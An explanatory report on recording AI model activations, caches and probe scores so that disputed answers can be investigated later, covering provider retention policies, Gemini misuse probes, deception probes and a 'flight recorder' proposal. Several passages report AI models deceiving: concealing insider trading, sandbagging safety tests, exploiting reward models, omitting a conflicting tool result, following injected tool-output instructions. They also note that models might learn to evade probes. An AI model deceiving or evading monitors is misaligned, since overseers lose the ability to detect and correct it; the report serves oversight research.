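A provider that wants to keep keys and values for a long time has to move them from GPU memory to cheaper storage. DeepSeek did this in August 2024 and believed it was the first large provider to do so widely. It cut the price of cached input from $0.14 to $0.014 per million tokens and charged nothing for the storage (DeepSeek, 2024). For a 128,000-token prompt that was mostly repeated, the wait for the first token fell from 13 seconds to half a second.

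DeepSeek could afford this because its models compress their keys and values. Attention runs as many parallel units called heads. In an ordinary model, the cache takes up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, replaces the separate keys and values with one short list per layer, from which every head works out what it needs. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the length of that list in DeepSeek-V2 as 576 numbers, 64 of which encode the token's position.

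*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, compared with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for LLaMA-3.1 405B. The model has the same width and number of layers as Kimi K2, so its residual stream would take 874 KB per token, about twelve times as much as its cache.

DeepSeek later published figures for one day of traffic, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* dates to 27 to 28 February 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models received 608 billion input tokens, of which the disk cache supplied 342 billion (56.3%), and generated 168 billion output tokens.

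The models computed new keys and values for about 434 billion tokens that day. If DeepSeek saved them all, at 70 KB per token, it wrote about 30 PB to disk. A single-layer log of the same tokens would have taken about 6 PB, so its daily volume is probably well within what a large provider's storage already handles. The extra expense would come from keeping the log for sixty days, whereas DeepSeek cleared unused cache entries within hours or days.

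### Smaller caches and more repetition in 2026

DeepSeek has since shrunk its cache much further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a length of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs only 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with a long-lived cache of 890 bytes per token, about 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model needed. Several of its layers share one set of keys and values, and most of the numbers take up about 4 bits each.

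DeepSeek keeps this part of the cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. Its current guide for customers, *Context Caching*, gives a looser range of a few hours to a few days. A second part, which covers only the most recent tokens, stays in the servers' main memory for a few minutes.

At 890 bytes per token, a provider handling a trillion tokens a day could keep sixty days of cache in 53 PB. The disks would cost about $750,000 at the price used earlier. The 2,000-token conversation would take 1.8 MB.

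Repetition in prompts has also grown, at least among software agents. vLLM (2026) describes AgentX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from real sessions with coding agents. The median request contains 142,000 tokens of input and produces 444 tokens of output, and the cache can supply more than 96% of the input.

This helps estimate how much of the traffic is new, which the published token volumes don't show. A log that stored the activations for repeated text only once would need less than a twentieth of the space implied by the raw token count for traffic like AgentX's, and a little over half for DeepSeek's traffic in February 2025.

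### What Google charges to store a prompt

A second market price comes from Google, which caches prompts automatically but also lets customers pay by the hour to store a particular prompt. In Google's October 2026 price list, this storage costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.50 for the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Flash price rises to $1 in January 2027.

At those rates, storing the 2,000-token conversation for sixty days would cost about $13 on Gemini 3.1 Pro or $1.44 to $2.88 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator going by these prices would conclude that even a record much smaller than a full log was unaffordable.

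But these prices are for storage from which a GPU can load keys and values almost at once, and Google has to reserve the space whether or not the customer returns. An investigator can wait hours for a file and so does not need storage this fast. Google does not publish the size of Gemini's cache, but if it were 70 KB per token, the whole conversation would take up 140 MB, and keeping it in standard cloud storage for sixty days would cost about half a cent. Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than 2,000 times that. Even at LLaMA-3.1 405B's 516 KB per token, Google's price would be about 300 times the cost of standard storage.

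The prices also reflect commercial decisions. Google's storage charge for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on the same day as its input price, which looks like the end of an introductory discount rather than a change in hardware costs. DeepSeek charged nothing for storage.

Judging by Google's price, this kind of storage is too expensive to use for disputes. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, storing a prompt for half an hour costs more than processing it again from scratch, which costs $2 per million tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

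### Why a cache cannot serve as a log

If the disputed conversation took place on a service with a prompt cache, the cache entry would be gone sixty days later, since even DeepSeek guarantees only three days. But a longer lifetime alone would not make the cache a useful log.

The main problem is that the cache leaves out the residual stream. Attention computes keys and values from the residual stream, which discards some of the information in it. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer caches 576 numbers computed from a vector of 7,168, and there is no general way to rebuild the vector from them. Probes, SAEs and lenses trained on the residual stream would not work on the cached numbers. Researchers could train new probes on keys and values, but those probes could find only the information that attention preserved.

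The newest caches preserve even less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and it computes the long-lived keys and values for the upper 20 from the output of layer 20. If the information that a claim was false first appeared in a token's activations at layer 30, that token's entry in the long-lived cache would not include it.

The cache may also lack the model's answer. By default, OpenAI caches a prompt up to the end of the latest message from the user, the customer's software or a tool. The model's reply comes after that point, so it enters the cache only if the user continues the conversation and the software sends the reply back as part of the next prompt. If the user stopped at the disputed answer, OpenAI's cache would not contain it. DeepSeek also saves the keys and values at the end of each response, so its cache would include the answer.

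The cache also omits short conversations. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Customers can also choose which parts of a prompt to cache, and they have no reason to pick the parts that someone may dispute.

Finding an entry would also be difficult. OpenAI keeps each one on an individual machine and sends new requests to the machine most likely to hold a match. *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* (Clark, 2025) explains that providers look up entries by a hash, a short code computed from the prompt that nobody can directly turn back into text. A server can quickly check whether it holds a given prompt, but an investigator cannot search by user, date or subject and would need the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions.

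An operator could fix some of these problems by copying cache entries to an archive before they expire and labelling each with its conversation. This would take much less storage than a full log, especially with caches as small as DeepSeek's. But the operator would also have to store the text to make sense of the record, and with the text and the original weights it could recompute the residual stream, which is more informative than the cache.

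The cache can complicate that recomputation. When the short-lived part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache has expired, the server rebuilds it only approximately, so the activations for the rest of the prompt depend slightly on where the cached text ended. DeepSeek found almost no effect on the quality of answers, but a later replay might not reproduce the original activations exactly unless the operator recorded what came from the cache.

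### Whether cached activations count as retained data

Zero data retention is a contract term under which a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Businesses ask for it when they handle medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse. If it approves a customer for zero data retention, it leaves the customer's content out of those logs and ignores any request to store responses, with a few exceptions. A separate option, Private Safety Processing, adds automated safety checks.

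Cached activations are hard to classify because the provider computes them from prompts and responses, but they are neither. OpenAI classes them as "application state" and lists them as a limitation on its zero-retention terms. For many older models, it offers a cache that usually lasts 5 to 10 minutes after the last use, and zero-retention customers get this cache by default. GPT-5.5 doesn't support this setting, so OpenAI can store a zero-retention customer's keys and values for up to a day.

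Customers' control over caching varies by provider. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, moves keys and values to storage on the GPU machines when memory is full. The details about Google come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

| Provider | Where the cache can sit | Maximum time | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted storage on GPU machines | 24 hours | Yes, for each request on GPT-5.6 and later |
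| Microsoft | Memory, or storage on GPU machines | 24 hours | No |
| Google | Memory, or encrypted durable storage | 24 hours | Yes, for each project |

Google has changed its view of whether caching is compatible with zero data retention. In October 2025, Google Cloud told customers that to achieve zero data retention "you must disable data caching". By May 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* said that caching in memory "does not violate zero data retention". The October 2026 terms add durable caching, which writes keys and values to storage when memory runs out. It is on by default, and Google advises customers to turn it off if their policies forbid storing customer data at rest (on a medium that keeps data without power). Google therefore seems to treat stored keys and values as customer data, and to consider writing them to storage more serious than holding them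 in memory.

Clark, writing for OpenRouter, argues that caching is not retention because providers keep the tensors briefly, only to save computation, and do not store the text with them. OpenRouter checked this with the large clouds that host proprietary models. Clark adds that keeping the tensors on encrypted drives next to the GPUs is hardly riskier than keeping them in memory, and that customers who ask for zero data retention do not mean to give up caching. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many providers and labels which of them offer zero data retention, so it has a commercial interest in this view, which lets it label more services as compliant.

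The argument for calling this retention is that the tensors hold enough of the prompt for the model to continue as if it had just read it. Clark describes recovering the text from them as difficult but concedes that recent research has challenged that assumption. Researchers have since shown that text can be recovered from other activations. Encryption protects the tensors from someone who steals a drive, but not from the provider, which must be able to decrypt them to use them.

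A cache can also leak information without anyone decoding the stored activations. OpenAI warns customers about cache-hit probing, in which someone submits guesses at another user's prompt and watches for signs that the text is already in the cache. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, so the risk is among users of the same customer's service. The customer can prevent it by giving each user a separate cache key.

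Clark's argument is stronger on time and purpose than on content. A copy that the provider deletes within a day and never inspects poses less risk than a permanent one, even if someone could in principle read it. But that defence would not cover an activation log, which the operator would keep for at least sixty days so that people could examine it.

An operator that honours zero data retention would therefore have to leave those customers out of its log, and it would not have their text to replay either. If one of them disputed an answer sixty days later, any surviving copy of the conversation would probably be the customer's own.

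## Google's Gemini probes: keeping a score in place of the activations

An operator can also run a probe on the activations while the model runs, save only the probe's score and discard the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

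Probe scores take up almost no space. If an operator handles a trillion tokens a day in conversations of 2,000 tokens and saves one 4-byte score per conversation, it stores 2 GB a day. Six months of scores would fit on a laptop. It is harder to know how much an investigator could learn from a score sixty days later.

### From an activation to a score

For a model with Kimi K2's width, a linear probe computes

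token score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₁₆₈x₇₁₆₈

where the x values are the activation and the w values are the learned weights. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from texts that they have already labelled, for example as attacks or harmless requests, and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe this procedure, applied to a single layer, as the baseline for monitoring activations. Google's probes read one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

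The simplest way to score a whole conversation is to average the token scores and add a constant, b:

s = average token score + b

probe output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The second line converts s to a number between 0 and 1. If the output exceeds a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm. The operator can treat an output of 0.9 as a 90% probability only after checking it against realistic data.

Averaging works badly when the important passage is short. Suppose the disputed 2,000-token conversation contains one false sentence of 20 tokens, each of which scores 4 on a probe for deception, while every other token scores −1. Suppose also that a second, honest conversation contains a single stray token that scores 4. With b at zero and an alarm for anything above zero, four ways of combining the scores give these results:

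| Rule | One false sentence | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Highest single token | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest moving average, with half the weight on the newest token | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens in a row | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The plain average misses the false sentence. The next two rules catch it but also flag the honest conversation. Only the 10-token average classifies both correctly in this example.

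Storing the token scores takes 8 KB for this conversation. It lets an investigator later try a different rule for computing the conversation score and see which sentence raised it, which isn't possible if the operator stores only the conversation score.

### What Google's probes caught and missed

Kramár and colleagues compared simple linear probes with more elaborate designs, such as an attention probe, which learns one set of weights to score each token and another to determine how much that token counts. The probe they selected for further tests combines ten such pairs and takes the highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row. They also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. The best of these performed about as well as the selected probe.

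The researchers set each probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google does not want to block legitimate users. The table gives results for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the prompt with an instruction to classify it. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000.

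| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
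| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The long attacks placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. The plain average missed nearly all of them because the code outweighed the request. The moving average caught them, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Using only the highest-scoring token could be even worse, and one probe of that type flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

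Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the stored activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's AI chips. At Kimi K2's width, the activations for a million-token prompt would take up 14 GB at a single layer. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

The selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as parts of a story, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

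The main advantage of a probe is that it costs little to run, because it uses activations the model has already computed. A second language model has to process the whole prompt again. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a probe at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model monitor. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

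### False alarms on new data

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured how much capturing one layer's activations slows a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight. These figures exclude running the probe itself, but a linear probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token.

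Reliable alarms were harder to achieve. In one of Gao's four tests, an AI agent received tool output containing hidden malicious instructions. A probe read the agent's activations just before its next step and predicted whether the agent would follow the instructions. Gao used 100 cases of safe behaviour to set a threshold that should have kept false alarms to 10%. On 75 new safe cases, the probe raised 14 false alarms (18.7%). A result this bad would have had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the new cases had resembled the original 100.

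The same threshold caught 20 of the 38 cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. A stricter threshold, meant to allow 5% false alarms, produced none but caught only 2 of the 38. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. These rates would therefore not apply to a service that makes one attempt.

In two other tests, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced lower rates, 2.0% in a test on high-stakes requests and 8.7% in one on whether a model would refuse a request. An operator still cannot assume that a threshold will hold when users or tasks change, so it would have to keep measuring false alarms on recent traffic and save the results with the scores.

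Repeated checks raise the rate too. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. An investigator who finds one alarm in a long conversation therefore needs to know how many times the probe ran.

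Calibration also requires enough independent harmless cases. Under Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate will stay below 5%, and 299 for a 1% limit. Gao's fourth test had only 23 cases available, too few to set any threshold.

### Whether a probe can show that a model knew

Neither Google's misuse probes nor Anthropic's would show whether a model knew that its answer was false. Google's probes are applied only to the prompt, so they would score the disputed conversation for the user's apparent interest in cyberattacks, and the score would not depend on the answer. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic's probes are applied to the model's output as well as the input, at every layer, but are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

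Probes trained on deception are closer to what an investigator needs. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested one on Llama-3.3-70B in situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. They set the threshold so that 1% of unrelated chat responses raised an alarm, and the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged it insufficient as a robust defence.

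These numbers are encouraging, but the researchers had set up scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive, while the user in the running example asked a plain question. The probe was also tested on separating lies from ordinary chat. In a dispute over a false answer, the alternative to a lie is usually an honest mistake, and the probe may not separate those two. The operator would have to measure how often it flags mistakes as lies.

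Collecting the data for this is difficult because a false answer does not show whether the model had the correct information. Researchers can first check that the model answers a question correctly under neutral conditions, then look for cases where it answers the same question falsely. This is decent evidence that the model had the correct information when it gave the false answer, but the model may still represent the fact differently in the second conversation.

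The share of disputed answers that are lies also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose a probe catches 95% of known falsehoods and raises false alarms on 1% of other answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a known falsehood, only about 9% of the probe's alarms will be correct. If one disputed answer in ten is a known falsehood, about 91% of the alarms on disputed answers will be correct. But if the false-alarm rate on honest mistakes were 10%, that 91% would fall to about 51%, and an alarm alone would be of little use to the investigator.

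It is also unclear how much probes add to a careful reading of the text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that text-only monitors cannot access what a model knows but does not express. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) tested the benefit of probes by giving a monitor the probe's token scores as well as the text. They found a weak improvement, which they considered encouraging.

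Training the model to avoid setting off a probe may also make the probe less reliable, since the model could learn to deceive in ways the probe does not detect. An operator that wants to use scores as evidence should therefore keep at least one probe out of training. The UK's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

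### What a stored score leaves out

A linear probe reduces an activation of 7,168 numbers to a single score. Many different activations produce the same score, so nobody can recover the original activation from it. An investigator who has only the score therefore can't later apply a better probe, or a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, such as the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026.

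A score also measures only what the operator chose to probe for in advance. If probes for cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm all gave low scores, those scores would not help resolve a user's complaint about a false statement about a medicine. Running many probes takes little compute, but the operator still has to anticipate the dispute and have suitable examples to train on.

Even a score for the right property is hard to interpret by itself. To make sense of a deception score of 0.83, an investigator needs to know which model and layer it came from, which tokens the probe read and how the probe combined them. The investigator also needs the probe's weights, the threshold in use at the time and the calibration data, which show how often honest answers score that high. Probes can become outdated when the operator updates the model, so the record must identify the exact version of both.

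Archiving all this takes little storage compared with logging activations. The weights of a linear probe take up 29 KB at Kimi K2's width. A calibration set of activations from one layer, covering 1,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, would take up 29 GB, and the operator would need to store it only once for each version of the model. An investigator could use that set to test a new probe on known cases and find out whether the old one tended to make a particular kind of mistake.

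The missing text is the more serious gap. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so the full input and the model's weights already determine all the information the activations contain. A probe can only make that information easier to find, though often much easier. An operator that keeps the text and the weights can therefore recompute the activations and apply any probe it likes. It can also use methods that require running the model again and so would not work on stored activations. One of these, which Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing, adds a description of the monitoring task to the prompt before the probe reads the activations.

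A stored score is still useful alongside the text because it shows what the operator's monitoring system reported at the time, which may matter if the user claims that the operator ignored a warning. If recomputing the score later gives a very different number, the operator has a reason to look for an error or a change in the model.

### Which scores providers keep

Large providers already keep the results of automated safety checks, but mainly to enforce their rules against misuse. They generally do not disclose whether a result came from a probe or from a classifier that reads text.

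OpenAI says its 30-day abuse-monitoring logs include classifier outputs, so those outputs would usually be gone if a user complained after sixty days. Zero data retention keeps "customer content" out of these logs, but OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content, so the wording appears to let OpenAI keep them.

Private Safety Processing, the optional system for zero-retention customers, keeps content on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, because some kinds of misuse are not visible in a single one. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI sees the category and severity of the alert but not the prompts or responses. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

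OpenAI has also developed a version that keeps the content on its own servers, where its staff review it only if the law requires them to. A third option, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI can require either arrangement for particular customers and models.

If the disputed conversation had gone through Private Safety Processing under zero data retention, OpenAI would at most have a record such as "cyber misuse, high severity". It would most likely have no record, because a false answer to an ordinary question would not match any category of misuse. The customer might still have the text, but only OpenAI could run the model on it again.

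Anthropic keeps some scores for much longer. For consumer products, its *How long do you store my data?* limits storage to two years for conversations that its systems flag as breaking its usage policy and seven years for the accompanying classification scores. An older version of the policy, *How long do you store personal data*, applied the seven-year limit to scores from all its products. Businesses using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must accept 30-day retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

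The seven-year limit shows that a provider can keep scores for a long time, but it helps little in a dispute about truthfulness. It covers conversations that the system flagged as misuse, and a user who received a false answer has usually broken no rule. Anthropic may also keep a score for up to five years after deleting the text, when nobody can recompute the score or check it against the conversation.

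Anthropic also wants monitors that look for misaligned behaviour by the model itself. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that interpretability is needed to catch such behaviour as it happens in training and deployment. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. If such a monitor saved written descriptions of the activations, an investigator would have more to examine than a single score, but would need the activations or a replay to check whether the descriptions left out or invented any details.

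## The flight recorder proposal: summaries by default, full capture on an alarm

An investigator can learn very little from a single score, but a full log is too large to keep for all traffic. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, by the AI safety organisation COAI Research, proposes a recorder that normally saves short summaries and switches to saving every activation when something looks wrong. It is meant for agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by running code or making purchases. COAI presents this as a first research idea, not a working system.

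### The four levels

| Level | What the recorder saves | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run number, hash of the input, model version, results of safety checks | Routine record |
| 1 | Active SAE features, or the overall size of the activations, at each layer | Noticing changes in behaviour |
| 2 | Mean and variance of the residual stream, or its projections onto a few directions | Noticing anomalies |
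| 3 | All activations for flagged intervals | Investigation |

Separate software checks the agent's behaviour as it runs. If the software detects a possible violation, such as an attempt to access sensitive data, the recorder switches to level 3 for the next N steps. COAI does not suggest a value for N.

COAI also argues that level 0 is enough to recompute the activations later. But level 0 contains only a hash of the input, so the operator would have to keep the tokens as well. The higher levels would then mainly be useful if the operator could no longer run the model or if a replay didn't match the original run.

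### SAE features

The recorder can save each active feature's number in 4 bytes and its strength in 2. If 100 features are active, that makes 600 bytes per token at one layer, about 1/24 the size of the activation. The disputed 2,000-token conversation would take 1.2 MB.

COAI suggests storing features at every layer, which would cancel out the saving. At 61 layers the features take 36,600 bytes per token, more than the raw activations from two layers. An operator with that much space would probably do better to store the raw activations, since later tools could still read them.

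Computing the features also takes work. For Kimi K2, an SAE with eight times as many features as the model's width would need about 411 million multiplications per token. The model uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so one SAE would add roughly 1.3% to its computation, and 61 SAEs would add nearly 80%.

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, already runs an SAE on live traffic. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) explains that the aim was to filter personal information out of users' messages to Rakuten's agents before further processing. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs on each message alongside the model that answers. An SAE converts the small model's activations at a middle layer into 32,768 features, which a classifier uses to decide whether each token is part of a name, address, phone number or email address.

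The classifier reached an F1 score of 96%, which combines the share of personal information it found with the share of its flags that were correct. The same small model scored 51% when Goodfire asked it to do the task. Larger models could do about as well as the classifier when asked, but they cost 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much.

Running an SAE on every message is therefore affordable, at least on a small model. But Rakuten's system would not help in a dispute, because the activations come from Llama rather than the model that wrote the answer.

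A list of features also omits any concept the SAE has no feature for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an example when they asked AI agents to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. Giving the agents the SAE did not reliably help them find the underlying cause. Similarly, a record of the disputed conversation might show features for the subject of the answer but none indicating whether the model represented the answer as false.

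Saving only features also limits the investigator to the interpretability methods in use when the log was recorded. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that people can interpret a model's individual neurons, the units inside its feed-forward networks, without learning a separate set of features. An investigator who preferred that method could not recover the neurons' activations from a list of SAE features.

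A recorder can shrink the record further by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model, and saving one set of features for it. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A judge model picked the right turn from ten candidates 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using features for each token. But it rated the averaged features the better description of the turn 77% of the time.

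In one of their examples, the model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features for individual tokens concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. This result looks promising for disputes, although it does not show that the model represented its answer as wrong when giving it. The averaged features for a ten-turn conversation would take up only 6 KB.

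### Statistics and projections

Storing the mean and variance of a token's activation at each of 61 layers takes 244 bytes per token. An operator might use them to detect a hardware fault or a very unusual input, but would learn almost nothing from them about whether an answer was truthful.

A projection preserves more specific information. The software computes it the same way as a linear probe's score, using a fixed list of weights called a direction. Ten projections at one layer take 20 bytes per token.

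How useful they are depends on the choice of directions. COAI suggests principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. These may not be the directions that matter in a dispute. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared PCA with directions derived from labelled examples, testing how well each could tell whether a document had been in the model's training data. It measured accuracy as the probability that a document from the training data would score higher than one from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. On Mistral-7B, PCA scored 0.825 and the labelled directions scored 0.969. On two other models the gap was less than 0.03.

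Directions based on labels therefore work better but, like probes, they cover only properties that the operator has foreseen.

### Written descriptions

The summaries that are easiest to read are the written descriptions from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. The copy of the model that writes them and the copy that rebuilds the activation both first learn from summaries of ordinary text that Claude has written. Reinforcement learning then rewards the writing copy for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as

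fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is the score for always guessing the mean activation. The trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they lost 20–40% of the variation.

Further training did not reduce the rate at which the tool invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. In tests, claims about recurring themes were true more often than isolated details, which supports looking for such themes. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and the same method doesn't work for a claim that the model knew its answer was false.

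One of their cases is fairly close to a dispute about truthfulness. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method, which traces how features influence an answer, confirmed that Claude had relied on its own earlier calculation.

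This kind of analysis needs a record of the right tokens and the right layer. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each response. They detected less awareness of being tested than Claude had openly expressed, apparently because the sample tended to miss the relevant passage. In the Haiku investigation, a tool trained on a layer just before the middle of the model detected the hidden idea about reward models, but tools trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not.

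Each description is about 500 tokens long and takes up 2 KB when stored as token numbers, about a seventh of the size of the activation. Most of the expense is in generating it. Describing every token of the disputed conversation would take a million generated tokens and cost roughly $3 to $7 at the prices used earlier, which is reasonable for a serious complaint. But an operator that described all its traffic, at a trillion tokens a day, would have to generate 500 trillion tokens of descriptions a day, nearly five times Google's total daily traffic in May 2026.

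Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for describing every token of a transcript at around 10,000 tokens, so the example conversation is short enough to describe in full once a dispute begins.

### What a mixed policy would cost

The table compares the summaries, using Kimi K2's dimensions. The size of the metadata is a rough estimate.

| Record | Bytes per token | 2,000-token conversation | Six months at a trillion tokens a day |
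|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.1 | 200 bytes | 18 TB |
| SAE features averaged over each of ten turns | 3 | 6 KB | 546 TB |
| Ten projections, one layer | 20 | 40 KB | 3.6 PB |
| Mean and variance, 61 layers | 244 | 488 KB | 44 PB |
| 100 SAE features, one layer | 600 | 1.2 MB | 109 PB |
| Written descriptions, one layer | 2,000 | 4 MB | 364 PB |
| 100 SAE features, 61 layers | 36,600 | 73 MB | 6,660 PB |

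Suppose an operator saves SAE features from one layer for all traffic and captures every layer for 0.1% of it. The average is

600 + 0.001 × 874,496 ≈ 1,474 bytes per token

Over six months this comes to 268 PB, about a tenth the size of a single-layer log and 1/600 the size of a full log. The disks would cost about $3.8 million. Renting archive storage would cost about $268,000 a month, and standard storage about $5.4 million.

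More than half of that space would go to the 0.1% of traffic with full capture, so the total depends heavily on how often the alarm goes off. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a deception probe with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. If 1% of traffic triggered full capture, the store would grow to 1.7 EB, about two-thirds the size of a single-layer log. The operator could set a stricter threshold, but the probe would miss more deceptive answers.

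### When no alarm sounds

COAI likens the switch to full capture to aircraft recorders saving more detailed data during take-off, landing or anomalies. But, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out, a flight recorder runs continuously while the aircraft operates. Investigators can use it even if nobody noticed a problem during the flight.

COAI's recorder saves full activations only if an alarm goes off during the conversation. A false answer to an ordinary question would probably not set one off, since it involves no forbidden tool, toxic language or sensitive data. The user in the running example complained sixty days later, by which time only the summaries would be left. If alarms were unrelated to whether answers were false, the chance that the recorder had saved full activations for that conversation would be 0.1%.

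A deception probe would improve those odds but bias the record, because the operator would have full activations only for the answers that the probe flagged. If researchers later developed a better probe, they could not use it to find the lies that the first one missed.

Full capture covers only the steps after an alarm. If the alarm sounds after the model has given a false answer, the activations behind that answer are already gone. The operator could fix this by immediately running the conversation through the model again. At Goodfire's speed, one server would process 2,000 tokens in about a seventh of a second.

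Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led it to report three incidents in July, but missed the January 2026 incident described earlier. Anthropic found that one while assembling transcripts for METR, and then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic could widen its search because it had kept the text. Under the flight recorder proposal, it would have full activations from the January incident only if an alarm had gone off at the time.

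### Sampling, buffers and high-stakes uses

An operator could fully capture a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for alarms. Dapper, Google's system for tracing requests through its software, sampled one request in 1,024, according to Kovrr's *what opentelemetry can and cannot tell you about your ai agents*. At that rate, the log would miss 99.9% of disputed answers.

Random samples are still worth keeping, because an investigator who finds a suspicious feature in a disputed answer needs to know how often it appears in honest ones. A 0.1% sample would give an operator of this size about 500,000 conversations a day, far more than it needs for that purpose.

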